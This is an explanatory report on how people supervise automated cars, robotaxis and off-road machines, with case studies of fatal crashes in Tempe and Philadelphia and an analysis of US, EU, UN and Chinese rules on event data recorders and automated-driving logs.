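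Investigators put a test driver in the same model in the same posture, holding a phone where she had held the object. When he looked at the phone, the software recorded "Front Windshield". The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. The NTSB considers phone use likely, although neither it nor the police got any data from her phone. She had also been drinking. A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre, and Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired at 0.08. A drunk driver staring at the road would leave the same gaze record as a driver reading a phone, and she may have been both drunk and reading her phone.

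The software could not make up for either driver. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford was worried that cars would brake hard for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this situation, in which drivers had to be most alert. In Philadelphia the combined radar and camera data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where automatic emergency braking required 5.

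The NTSB asked Ford to add warnings for accumulated glances away from the road, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and to time alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away. Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, and noted that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol.

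Better alerts may not be enough, because decades of research in several industries show that people are poor at watching automation. The NTSB thinks keeping the driver involved is a stronger approach than issuing warnings. For example, some cars share the steering with the driver and hold the lane a little less precisely, which seems to keep people engaged. But that only works with hands on the wheel, and companies like Ford are selling hands-free driving.

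### The crash in Tempe

One might expect a safety operator, who is paid to watch, to be more attentive than a private driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's sensor log and an inward-facing camera.

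| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classified as an unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
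| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path; a one-second pause in braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
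| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds afterwards |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

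Uber's engineers deliberately built in the pause in braking because they were worried about false alarms. When the software registered an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within the engineers' braking limit after that second, it was designed only to slow gently and sound an alert. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking on, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

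All this left the operator as the main safeguard. She had put her phone in the console at the start of the trip, and the provider's records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information from the ADS, but the tablet's log contained no interaction near the time of the crash. She looked down for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

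At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the police thought the road allowed needs about 170 feet to stop. The operator would have had to start reacting about 2.8 seconds before the impact, and she had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds before it. A monitor with Ford's five-second limit would have alerted her one second before the impact, when she looked up anyway. A three-second limit would have alerted her three seconds before, which was barely enough time to stop.

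Uber had the camera but no such monitor. Managers could watch the recordings afterwards, but they told the NTSB that they rarely did random checks and usually watched after somebody had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Nine got more training and nine lost their jobs. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators. Nobody seems to have reviewed this operator's recordings, even though she had driven the route 73 times. The company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

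Until the previous autumn, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator so that it could run more cars, which removed another check. The second person's duties did not include supervising the first, but having a colleague in the car would have made it hard for an operator to watch television for half an hour.

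The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It resumed testing that December at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and real-time monitoring of their attention. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause.

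In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The courts punished only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### From the car's request to the agent's answer

Many companies have moved the human from the cab to a desk. This reduces the problem of boredom but makes delay more important. In remote assistance, the software first has to detect that it needs help. It then sends a question with images, which waits until an agent is free. The agent looks at an unfamiliar street, works out what is going on and replies. When the reply reaches the car, the software may check it against its own sensor data before the car moves.

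A vehicle moving at a constant v feet per second travels vt feet during a delay of t seconds (1 mph is 1.47 feet per second). Waymo's figure for its domestic agents is 150 milliseconds each way, or 0.3 seconds for a round trip. The other delays in the table are assumptions about how long it might take to add one quick human reaction, or to read a scene and answer a question.

| Total delay | At 10 mph | At 25 mph | At 45 mph | At 65 mph |
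|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds (network only) | 4 feet | 11 feet | 20 feet | 29 feet |
| 2 seconds (network and a quick reaction) | 29 feet | 73 feet | 132 feet | 191 feet |
| 10 seconds (reading the scene and answering) | 147 feet | 367 feet | 660 feet | 953 feet |

Nearly all of the 10-second delay comes from the person, so even an instant connection would not let an agent rescue a moving car from a sudden hazard. Remote assistance is safe only if the car can wait for the answer, either by standing still or by driving on in a way that is safe whatever the agent says. Remote driving needs quick reactions, so Tesla's 10 mph limit for its remote staff seems sensible.

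Waiting for a free agent can take longer than everything else combined. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely, queueing theory gives the average wait for a single agent as

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time to handle a request and ρ is the fraction of the agent's time that requests take up. Say each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. With 30 cars, the agent is busy half the time and the average wait is one minute. With 43 cars, Waymo's approximate ratio, it is two and a half minutes, and with 54 cars it is nine. At 60 cars the queue grows without limit.

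Waits are much rarer when the agents share one queue. If 70 agents serve 3,000 cars this way, at the same rate of requests, only about one request in 200 has to wait. A high ratio of cars to agents is therefore not alarming by itself. The danger is that one event can make many cars ask for help at once. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and 300 of those cars asked for help together, the last would wait four minutes for an agent, probably in the middle of a junction.

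These rates are invented. As long as companies keep their real intervention rates secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a staffing level is generous or reckless.

The problem in Austin was the agent's wrong answer rather than delay, because the car could have waited. A wrong "no" could send the car past children crossing the road, which is far worse than the minute's delay to an empty car that a wrong "yes" would have caused. A company could guard against a wrong "no" by having a second agent confirm it, or by keeping the car stopped while its own sensors detect flashing red lights. It is too early to say that either step would have prevented what happened, because the NTSB has not yet established why the car moved.

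Remote assistance also does nothing when the software misreads a scene without requesting help. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had also driven through construction zones at speed.

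On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a public docket for its first update of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics, Mondaq reports. The guidance would not be binding. A bill in Congress would set binding rules for emergencies. It would require a hotline that responds to emergency crews within 30 seconds and give companies two minutes to comply with an order to keep their vehicles out of an area. The bill does not limit how long a car may wait for a remote agent.

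### Mines, farms and building sites

Off the road, safety depends less on someone watching the machine constantly than on keeping people away from it. An exclusion zone is an area that nobody may enter while the machine works, and the machine stops if somebody does. The zone must be large enough for the machine to stop before it reaches the person. A haul truck at 25 mph might need one second to detect a person and start braking, and then slow at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, which is plausible for a heavy vehicle on gravel. It would travel about 140 feet before stopping. A person walking towards it would cover another 33 feet in that time, so the boundary ahead of the truck would have to be at least 175 feet away, and further on a downhill slope.

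A mine can fence off a whole pit and put transponders on every vehicle that enters. A building site can't easily do the same for an excavator, because people need to work close to it and the layout changes every day. A farm has few people about, but hedges and tall crops can hide them, and public footpaths can bring in passers-by. A system that locates people by their tags does not protect a child or a visiting surveyor who isn't wearing one.

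A machine's current position does not show people where it will go next. In 2014 an autonomous haul truck at an iron ore mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart driven by a person, and the two collided. The state's mines department investigated and found that the cart's driver had not been fully aware of the truck's intended route. A supervisor in a control room could have had both vehicles on the screen and still missed the conflict, if the truck was following a planned path and the driver was deciding where to steer the cart.

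The supervisor of an off-road machine often depends on a radio link, which hills, dust and other machines can interrupt. A stop button is useless if its signal can't reach the machine, so designers have the console send a "keep going" signal several times a second, and the machine stops itself when that signal has been missing for a set time. With a two-second limit, the haul truck would travel another 73 feet before it began to brake. A much shorter limit would stop it every time the radio cut out briefly, and a crew that loses an hour a day to false stops will look for a way to switch the function off.

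The right kind of emergency stop depends on what the machine is doing. One that shuts off the power immediately is right for a cutting tool near somebody's hand. For an excavator with a raised, loaded bucket, or a truck on a slope, it is usually safer to lower the load or stop the wheels before shutting off the power.

Restarting is also dangerous. If false stops are common, a remote supervisor may restart the machine several times a shift. After a true stop, the person who triggered it may still be standing behind the bucket, out of the camera's view. Even when the alarm has cleared, a restart therefore needs a fresh check of the whole zone, by sensors or by someone on site.

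### When the supervisor's view fails

Sooner or later the screen will freeze, dust will cover the lens, or the person in the driver's seat will fall asleep. The company should decide in advance what the machine does when this happens, because there will be no time to ask. A reasonable rule is that the machine continues only if its software is allowed to work in that place unsupervised. Otherwise it should slow down at once to allow time to hand over to someone who can see or to stop in the safest place within reach.

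Letting the machine continue without supervision is risky, even though nothing goes wrong most of the time, because software that needed a supervisor a minute ago still needs one. In Tempe, the car drove on for five seconds with nobody watching the road, and its emergency design relied on a person who was looking at a phone.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives everyone more time to react. The machine should slow enough to stop within the distance its working sensors cover. In a quarry, this delays the work by a few minutes. On a highway, slowing down can create a new danger. BlueCruise slows the car to 6 mph when a driver ignores every alert, and at night a car moving that slowly is a hazard for the traffic behind it.

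A handover works only if the new operator already has a clear view, working controls and enough time. A driver who has just looked up from a phone has not seen what happened in the previous minute, and in San Antonio eight seconds after an alert was not enough time. A remote driver may depend on the same link that has just failed. The software should keep braking and steering as if nobody will take over until the new operator confirms that they have control.

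Stopping is usually right for an excavator or a haul truck if the machine is stable and nobody is underneath the load. On the road, whether stopping is right depends on where the vehicle stops. Both Fords hit vehicles stopped in a traffic lane, and a driverless car that stops in front of a fire station can delay a fire engine. The shoulder is usually much safer than the lane, even if the car has to drive slowly and unsupervised for another quarter of a mile to reach it.

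## What the law already requires machines to record

When live supervision fails, an investigator can count only on the records the law requires. Any other records depend on what the manufacturer or fleet owner chose to save. The legal minimum for road vehicles is an event data recorder (EDR), which nearly every new car has, plus a running list of events if the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS).

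The list is much better evidence of who or what was driving, but few vehicles have to keep one. In January and February 2026, 69 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver assistance, according to the business reporter 刘 (2026) in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*. Regulators there had conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models only in December 2025. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the US totalled about 8,000 vehicles that year, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. So when a driver and a carmaker blame each other for a crash, the car will usually have driver assistance, and its EDR may be the only record for which the law sets any minimum.

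### The event data recorder

An EDR keeps a few seconds of readings in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. If a crash exceeds a set severity or deploys the airbags, the recorder copies those readings into permanent memory. Capacitors supply the power in case the crash has cut off the battery. Under the US rule, the recorder must lock the data if the airbags deployed, so that a later event cannot overwrite them.

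US law lets carmakers choose whether to install an event data recorder (EDR), as NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) explains. If they put one in a light vehicle, it must save 15 items listed in the rule. NHTSA proposed making EDRs compulsory in 2012 but dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every carmaker was already fitting them. It estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had an EDR that met the rule. The rule does not cover heavy trucks, including those driven by an automated driving system (ADS).

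Until the agency changed the rule, an event data recorder (EDR) had to save speed, braking and throttle readings twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash, or 11 readings of each. The amended rule requires ten readings a second for 20 seconds, or 201 of each. At 60 mph, this extends the recording from the last 440 feet to the last third of a mile and shortens the distance between readings from 44 feet to about 9 feet.

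The agency chose 20 seconds based on a study by researchers at Virginia Tech. They first looked at existing EDR data and found that five-second recordings missed the start of evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used recordings of everyday driving from two projects to measure how long the actions before a crash can last. Twenty seconds was enough for 90 percent of cases. Without intersections, which take longer because a driver approaches, perhaps stops, and then has to cross, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

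Carmakers and the engineering body SAE International criticised the study because some of its older recorders registered only steering changes of more than 16 degrees, and many of the cars lacked modern safety features that might have prevented some of the crashes. NHTSA replied that the study had to use the available data. The criticism is fair, but it mostly concerns how often five seconds is too short and is not strong evidence that five seconds is enough.

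A twenty-second recording would probably have covered the whole 550-foot drive in Spring, Texas. Investigators could then have checked whether anyone released the accelerator long enough for the owner to climb into the back.

The original deadline for the longer recordings was September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a second amendment issued after petitions from industry, moved the start to September 2028. In the first year, a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply. The share then rises by a quarter each September, to 100 percent in 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

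The argument over the delay was partly about how much work the change involves. NHTSA's 2024 rule puts the extra memory for the three compulsory signals at about 570 bytes per crash, roughly a hundred words of plain text. General Motors said that its latest recorder saves 46 signals before a crash, and that sampling them all at the new rate would take 8,260 bytes per event instead of 720. That is still very little memory, and the agency pointed out that the rule does not require the higher rate for GM's additional signals. The suppliers' association made the stronger objection that writing more data takes longer, so the capacitors have to keep the recorder running for longer after the battery is cut off. Bigger capacitors can require a new circuit board, a new housing and perhaps new crash tests.

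NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. The carmakers' association said that the 2027 date might have forced some companies to disable EDR functions, which would have been legal because the rule covers only vehicles that have a recorder.

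### What an EDR shows about control

Longer recordings with more readings help to establish what the car did, but help less to establish who or what made it do so. The US rule requires only three signals over time: speed, brake on or off, and either the engine throttle or the accelerator pedal. It covers four others, including steering, only if the manufacturer chooses to record them.

Carmakers can comply by recording either the accelerator pedal's position or how far the throttle was open. In the Katy crash, the pedal reading contradicted the driver's claim that the car was driving itself. A throttle reading of 100 percent would have been consistent with either the driver pressing the pedal or the car driving itself, because software can open the throttle without anyone touching the pedal.

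The brake signal has a similar weakness. NHTSA acknowledges SAE's point that "brake on" may come from a foot resting on the pedal, or may be related to switching off cruise control. The rule also does not require a record of active safety features, although some manufacturers save one voluntarily. A car can therefore comply with the rule without recording whether automatic emergency braking or the driver slowed it down.

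When NHTSA consulted on the delay, a study group of the IEEE, an engineers' association, asked it to keep the 2027 date and adopt an IEEE standard for recorders that would distinguish human from machine operation. NHTSA went ahead with the delay and did not change the list of signals. A car built to the full standard in 2031 may therefore record its last third of a mile precisely without showing whether a person or the machine was driving.

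Europe has gone further and made event data recorders (EDRs) compulsory. UN Regulation 160 sets the requirements for EDRs in cars and vans, including 23 compulsory items of pre-crash data. Every new model in Europe has needed an EDR since July 2022, and every new vehicle since July 2024, according to NHTSA's summary in its 2024 rule. UN Regulation 169 covers EDRs for heavy vehicles, which the US rule leaves out.

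### The EU's 17 occurrences

The EU requires a separate log for vehicles that can drive without anyone in the cab. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. It does not cover Level 3 cars, which the Commission intended to bring under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Annex II of the EU regulation lists 17 occurrences that the automated driving system (ADS) must record while it is active.

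| Group | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Control | ADS activated or restarted; ADS deactivated |
| Remote assistance | Request sent to the remote agent; request or input received from the agent |
| Emergencies | Emergency operation starts; emergency operation ends; collision detected; EDR triggered; manoeuvre to a safe stop begins; safe stop reached |
| Faults | ADS failure; vehicle failure |
| Lane movements | Lane change starts, ends or is aborted; intentional lane crossing starts or ends |

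Each entry needs an occurrence flag, the date, the time to the nearest second, the GPS position and, "as appropriate", the reason. An auditor must also be able to identify the vehicle's software version at that moment.

Who had control is easier to establish under this regulation than for a Level 3 car, because the regulation restricts how control can change. A vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is standing still. A remote agent may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed at a standstill, but may not drive. The latest activation or deactivation entry should therefore show whether software was driving, without any need to work out when during a takeover the crash happened.

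The event data recorder (EDR) provides a cross-check. Anyone who downloads EDR data from one of these vehicles must also be able to retrieve the automated driving system (ADS) flags from at least the last 30 seconds before the recorder was triggered. If there were no flags in that period, the download must include at least the last activation or deactivation since the vehicle was switched on. A truck that crashes after two uneventful hours on its ADS would therefore still have a record that the ADS was on.

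If the Austin school bus incident had happened in Europe, with a car that complied with the regulation, an EDR would probably have saved nothing because there was no collision. The ADS log, however, would have one entry for the car's question to the agent in Michigan and another for the reply. Investigators would have more information than many do, because they could estimate from the times how long the agent took and check from the software version whether the car had received the recall update.

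The EU regulation requires a log entry when the agent sends an input, but does not clearly require the entry to include what the agent said. A manufacturer could perhaps comply by logging a code that means "reply received". If a car drove past a school bus, the log could then show the same flags in the same order whether the agent had wrongly answered "No" and the car had relied on it, or the agent had correctly answered "Yes" and the software had overridden the answer. In Austin the reply happens to have survived, but the EU's minimum requirements would not guarantee that.

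The log also contains nothing about what the remote agent could see. If a manufacturer's safety plan relies on remote agents, the regulation requires cameras, or something equivalent, that show the agent both the vehicle's surroundings and the space for occupants inside. But the recording duties in the same annex do not mention images, so a fully compliant vehicle can send the agent pictures of the interior and keep none of them.

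The regulation requires the clock to be accurate to within one second either way, and entries need only show whole seconds. Events stamped 08:00:05 and 08:00:06 could therefore be almost two seconds apart or nearly simultaneous. Entries that share a timestamp must show the order in which they happened. An auditor matching the log with a shop's security video may still be off by a second because of the vehicle's timestamps alone, and a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 37 feet in that time.

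People can also move these vehicles without the ADS. For maintenance, or after a safe stop, someone may drive at up to 6 km/h (about 4 mph) with a handheld remote control, provided that they stay within 10 metres and can see the vehicle. A bus moving at that speed can still crush someone against a wall. However, the duty to record applies only while the ADS is active. The log should include the time of any deactivation, but it need not include the commands sent from the remote control.

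The regulation is comparatively good at establishing which software and instructions applied. It requires a record of the software version, and the manufacturer must also write an operating manual that includes instructions for remote agents on handling failures and requests from the ADS. The approval authority gets a copy of the manual before the vehicle goes on sale, so an investigator can compare it with the company's later account of its procedures. However, the manual might not include the day-to-day guidance that agents work from.

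The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It changed several definitions and added an annex on self-parking vehicles, but did not change the 17 occurrences. It also began to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, starting with self-parking ones. The limit still applies to robotaxis and driverless trucks, which keeps the number of vehicles with this log small.

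### How quickly the log fills up

A footnote in the 2022 regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use. When the memory is full, the oldest entries go first. If a log holds N entries and the vehicle adds r entries a day, the oldest entry survives for

T = N / r days.

Six months is about 182 days, so the recommendation allows for roughly 14 entries a day. That is probably more than a vehicle needs if it switches its ADS on and off a few times a day and rarely needs help. A robotaxi can easily exceed it. One that works 18 hours a day and requests help from a remote agent once an hour would log 18 requests and 18 replies. If its ADS also switches on and off twice, the total is 40 entries a day, which would fill the log in about 62 days.

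| Entries per day | Days until the oldest entry is lost |
|---|---|
| 14 | 179 |
| 40 | 62 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 240 | 10 |

The last row shows what would happen if the same robotaxi also logged the start and end of 100 lane changes a day. The regulation avoids this by requiring most lane-movement entries only for the 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an aborted lane change or an EDR trigger. As a result, routine lane changes leave no entry, and an auditor cannot use the log to check a complaint that a vehicle keeps cutting in on cyclists.

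The 62 days are an estimate. The storage could last somewhat longer because elements recorded together can share a timestamp, but it may fill sooner if a car in a confusing city centre asks for help far more than once an hour. The regulation also requires overwriting to respect any EU or national rules on data availability, which could oblige a manufacturer to keep entries for longer.

Still, two months is short compared with how long complaints and lawsuits take. A parent might report in May that a driverless car passed a school bus in February. If the car has been working every day since, its memory no longer holds the exchange with the remote agent. The car would lose its entry for a minor collision in the same way, because the first-in, first-out rule deletes the oldest entries first, however important they are.

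The log would need too little memory for storage to be an obstacle. At 40 entries a day, six months of records would total about 7,300. Even at a generous 100 bytes each, they would take up 730 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

### The draft UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules that would add measurements and pictures to the flags, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The forum voted twice on essentially the same requirements because its members belong to two different treaties. One vote was under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Korea Herald reports that more than half of them took part and approved the rules unanimously. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the US, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no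 such mutual recognition.

The version under the 1958 agreement is draft UN Regulation 185. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is not yet binding. The United Nations opened an objection period in July that runs until the end of January 2027. If objections do not block the regulation, it takes effect on the day it counts as adopted. It will not bind a country that has objected or has said that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

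The version under the 1998 agreement is a Global Technical Regulation, a common text for countries to adopt into their own law. Until a country does so, the regulation does not add to what manufacturers there must record. Before the vote, NHTSA asked the American public to comment on the draft, including on how it might relate to future US rules.

China is further along, and its industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards that build on the global text and set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 刘 reports that the standard has been drafted and is awaiting approval. China has a separate national standard for the recorder, GB 44497-2024, so manufacturers selling there have to check both documents.

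The recorder in the UN rules is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It records a flag when the automated driving system leaves the conditions it can handle, according to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*. Around a triggering event, it also stores repeated measurements of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

The drafting group submitted its text with the box for whether images were compulsory left blank. A correction of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, made them compulsory for the seven seconds on either side of the trigger. The experts changed the recording specifications again before the June vote, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so anyone designing a recorder should work from the final text.

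These additions would help with the two audit questions that are hardest to answer from flags. The time series shows what the machine did, and the images show what was in front of it and therefore whether its operator had a chance to see the danger. In Tempe, seven seconds would have covered the whole time the software kept changing its classification of the woman. The images alone would not explain the changes; the sensor information would also have to include how the software classified her at each moment.

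Fourteen seconds of images take up far more space than a list of flags. At the 20 to 40 megabytes a second that Alhabib and Yadav give for all of a vehicle's cameras, they would come to between 280 and 560 megabytes, though compression or fewer cameras would reduce that a lot. A modern memory chip can easily hold that much, but the recorder also has to finish writing it after a crash that may have cut off the power. The suppliers raised the same objection to the US rule, which involves much less data.

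A requirement to record images may not cover images of people. GlobalAutoRegs and UNECE's guidance refer to vehicle motion, sensor information and "visual images", but mention neither a camera facing the seats nor a copy of the remote agent's screen. It would be unwise to assume that the UN rules require either unless the final annex says so explicitly. Images of the road alone could prove that the school bus in Austin was plainly visible to the car, but not that it was visible in the compressed picture sent to the remote agent in Michigan.

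The recorder also keeps images only when something triggers it. There was no collision in Austin, so a recorder triggered only by collisions would have kept the flags and discarded the picture of the bus. Whoever specifies the recorder has to decide whether a near miss should also count as a trigger.

These rules do not apply to driver assistance, which the new UN framework leaves out. The drivers in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes were using a hands-free system that was legally an aid to a human driver. If the same crashes happened in 2028 in cars with the same technology, the DSSAD rules would not require the cars to record any flags, however long the software had been steering.

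### Machines off the road

Excavators in quarries and haul trucks in mines fall outside the vehicle rules. In the EU, they come under the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, include two logging duties.

Control systems must log the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service, along with data on interventions. The log must cover the five years after each upload. "Intervention" here seems to mean a change to the software or its settings, and probably doesn't include a supervisor pressing the stop button.

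The other duty applies to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that are designed to work with some autonomy. They must record data about the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year after collection. This clearly covers an excavator that keeps learning at work, but it's debatable whether it covers one that runs a neural network whose training ended at the factory.

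Both logs are required only so that a national authority, on a reasoned request, can check that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. They are more useful for auditing software versions than the records required by the EU's road rules, since five years is much longer than a robotaxi's 62 days. A learning machine's log may also help explain what the machine perceived and why it acted. But neither duty clearly covers the actions of the people overseeing the machine. If a supervisor restarts an excavator after an alarm and the bucket hits someone, the provisions do not clearly require a record of who was at the console, which alert they saw or when they pressed the button.

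International standards such as ISO 17757 (earth-moving and mining machines) and ISO 18497 (farm machines) set safety requirements for autonomous machines. They bind a company only if a law, a contract or the site's own rules adopt them. A mine that wants a record of every remote command would therefore do well to write that into the purchase contract.

The EU's AI Act more broadly requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply this duty directly to vehicles that go through EU type approval, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2024 text did apply the duty to some AI safety components in machinery, though manufacturers should check the Act as amended before relying on that.

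### What the road rules leave out

The US EDR rule and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles require none of the records in the middle column of the table below. Draft UN Regulation 185 may require some of these records for vehicles with an ADS, mainly images and measurements. Many companies already save some of this information for their own use.

| Audit question | Record that neither rule requires | Closest existing duty |
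|---|---|---|
| Who had control? | The identity of the person in the cab or at the remote desk | EU: entries for activation, deactivation and remote input, without a name |
| Who had control? | Separate signals for a person's braking and the software's | US: brake on or off |
| Who had control? | A saved image of the cab | EU: a live view of the occupants' space, if remote agents are part of the safety plan |
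| What could the operator perceive? | Where the person in the driver's seat was looking | None in either rule |
| What could the operator perceive? | The image on a remote agent's screen | EU: the times of the request and the reply |
| What did the operator command? | The wording of the agent's reply, and whether the software followed it | EU: an entry that an input arrived, with a reason "as appropriate" |
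| What did the operator command? | Commands from a handheld remote control | EU: an entry when the ADS goes off |
| What did the machine do? | Speed and braking in an incident too mild to trigger the EDR | EU: position and time for each logged occurrence |
| Which version applied? | The working instructions that remote agents had that day | EU: the operating manual, and the software version for each entry |

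## Deciding whether to record people at the controls

Neither US nor EU road rules require companies to keep images of the person in the driver's seat or at the remote desk, so each company has to decide whether to keep them. Footage can show things that vehicle signals often cannot, such as whether anyone was in the seat, where they were looking, and whether their hands were free when the software prompted them to take over. But capturing the few seconds that matter requires filming hours of someone's working day or private journey.

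### When a cheaper signal would do

Other signals can often replace a camera. A seat sensor and a belt switch show whether someone was probably in the seat, and a gaze estimate shows roughly where that person was looking. A control-source flag records where a command came from, such as the brake pedal, the software or a remote desk. These signals take up far less memory than video and don't show anyone's face.

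The incidents below, all described earlier, give some idea of how often a camera would add anything.

| Incident | Open question about a person | Evidence that helped most | What video of the person would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, Texas | Was anyone in the driver's seat? | Seat, belt and pedal readings; the bent steering wheel | A direct answer, if the video had survived the fire |
| Katy, Texas | Did the driver mean to accelerate? | Accelerator pedal data | Little, unless a camera covered the footwell |
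| San Antonio | Was the driver watching the road? | Gaze log | Little |
| Philadelphia | Was the driver looking at the road or a phone? | One photograph and a test that copied her posture | Probably the answer |
| Tempe | Where was the safety operator looking? | Cab video | It was the main evidence |
| Austin | Why did the remote agent answer "No"? | None yet | Little; a copy of the agent's screen would help more |

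Federal investigators chose these cases mostly because someone had died, so they are a poor guide to ordinary collisions. Even among these cases, video was the main evidence only in Tempe, and a good log of the operator's gaze could have replaced much of it. To work out what she was looking at, investigators also needed records from the company streaming a television show to her phone, and the log from a separate tablet in the car that displayed information from the automated driving system.

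The Philadelphia case is a better argument for keeping images. Investigators there had reason to doubt the gaze log only because the car had also saved one photograph. If a car saves gaze estimates but deletes the images they came from, nobody can check the estimates. A few still pictures from the last half-minute would allow a check and reveal much less about the driver than continuous video.

For handovers, a camera supplements the logs. A pedal sensor is a more reliable record of who braked than a picture of someone's upper body. But when a Level 3 system issues a takeover request, the logged flags can't show that the person had a laptop on their knees for the first four seconds, which matters if the dispute is about whether the warning gave them enough time.

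### Cockpits, locomotives and trucks

Airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. In 2000 the NTSB also asked for cockpit cameras, but pilots' unions have long opposed them and US regulators have not required them on airliners. US passenger railways, by contrast, must record video in the cab but can choose whether to record sound.

The NTSB has recommended audio and image recorders on every locomotive since 2010. *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (NTSB, 2023) explains that the recommendation came from dozens of accident investigations. In some of them, the person driving the train had died, was seriously injured or could not remember the last moments. A federal advisory committee took up the subject in 2014 but never agreed on what to recommend. Congress then ordered cameras for passenger trains, and the Federal Railroad Administration's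 *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) set out the details.

Under that rule, intercity and commuter railways have until 12 October 2027 to fit inward- and outward-facing cameras on the lead locomotive of every passenger train. The cameras must run whenever the locomotive is moving. The railway must keep the last 12 hours of recordings in a crash-protected memory module or, according to the US Department of Transportation, on an alternative remote storage system. Congress set the 12-hour minimum, which is also the longest continuous shift the law allows a train crew.

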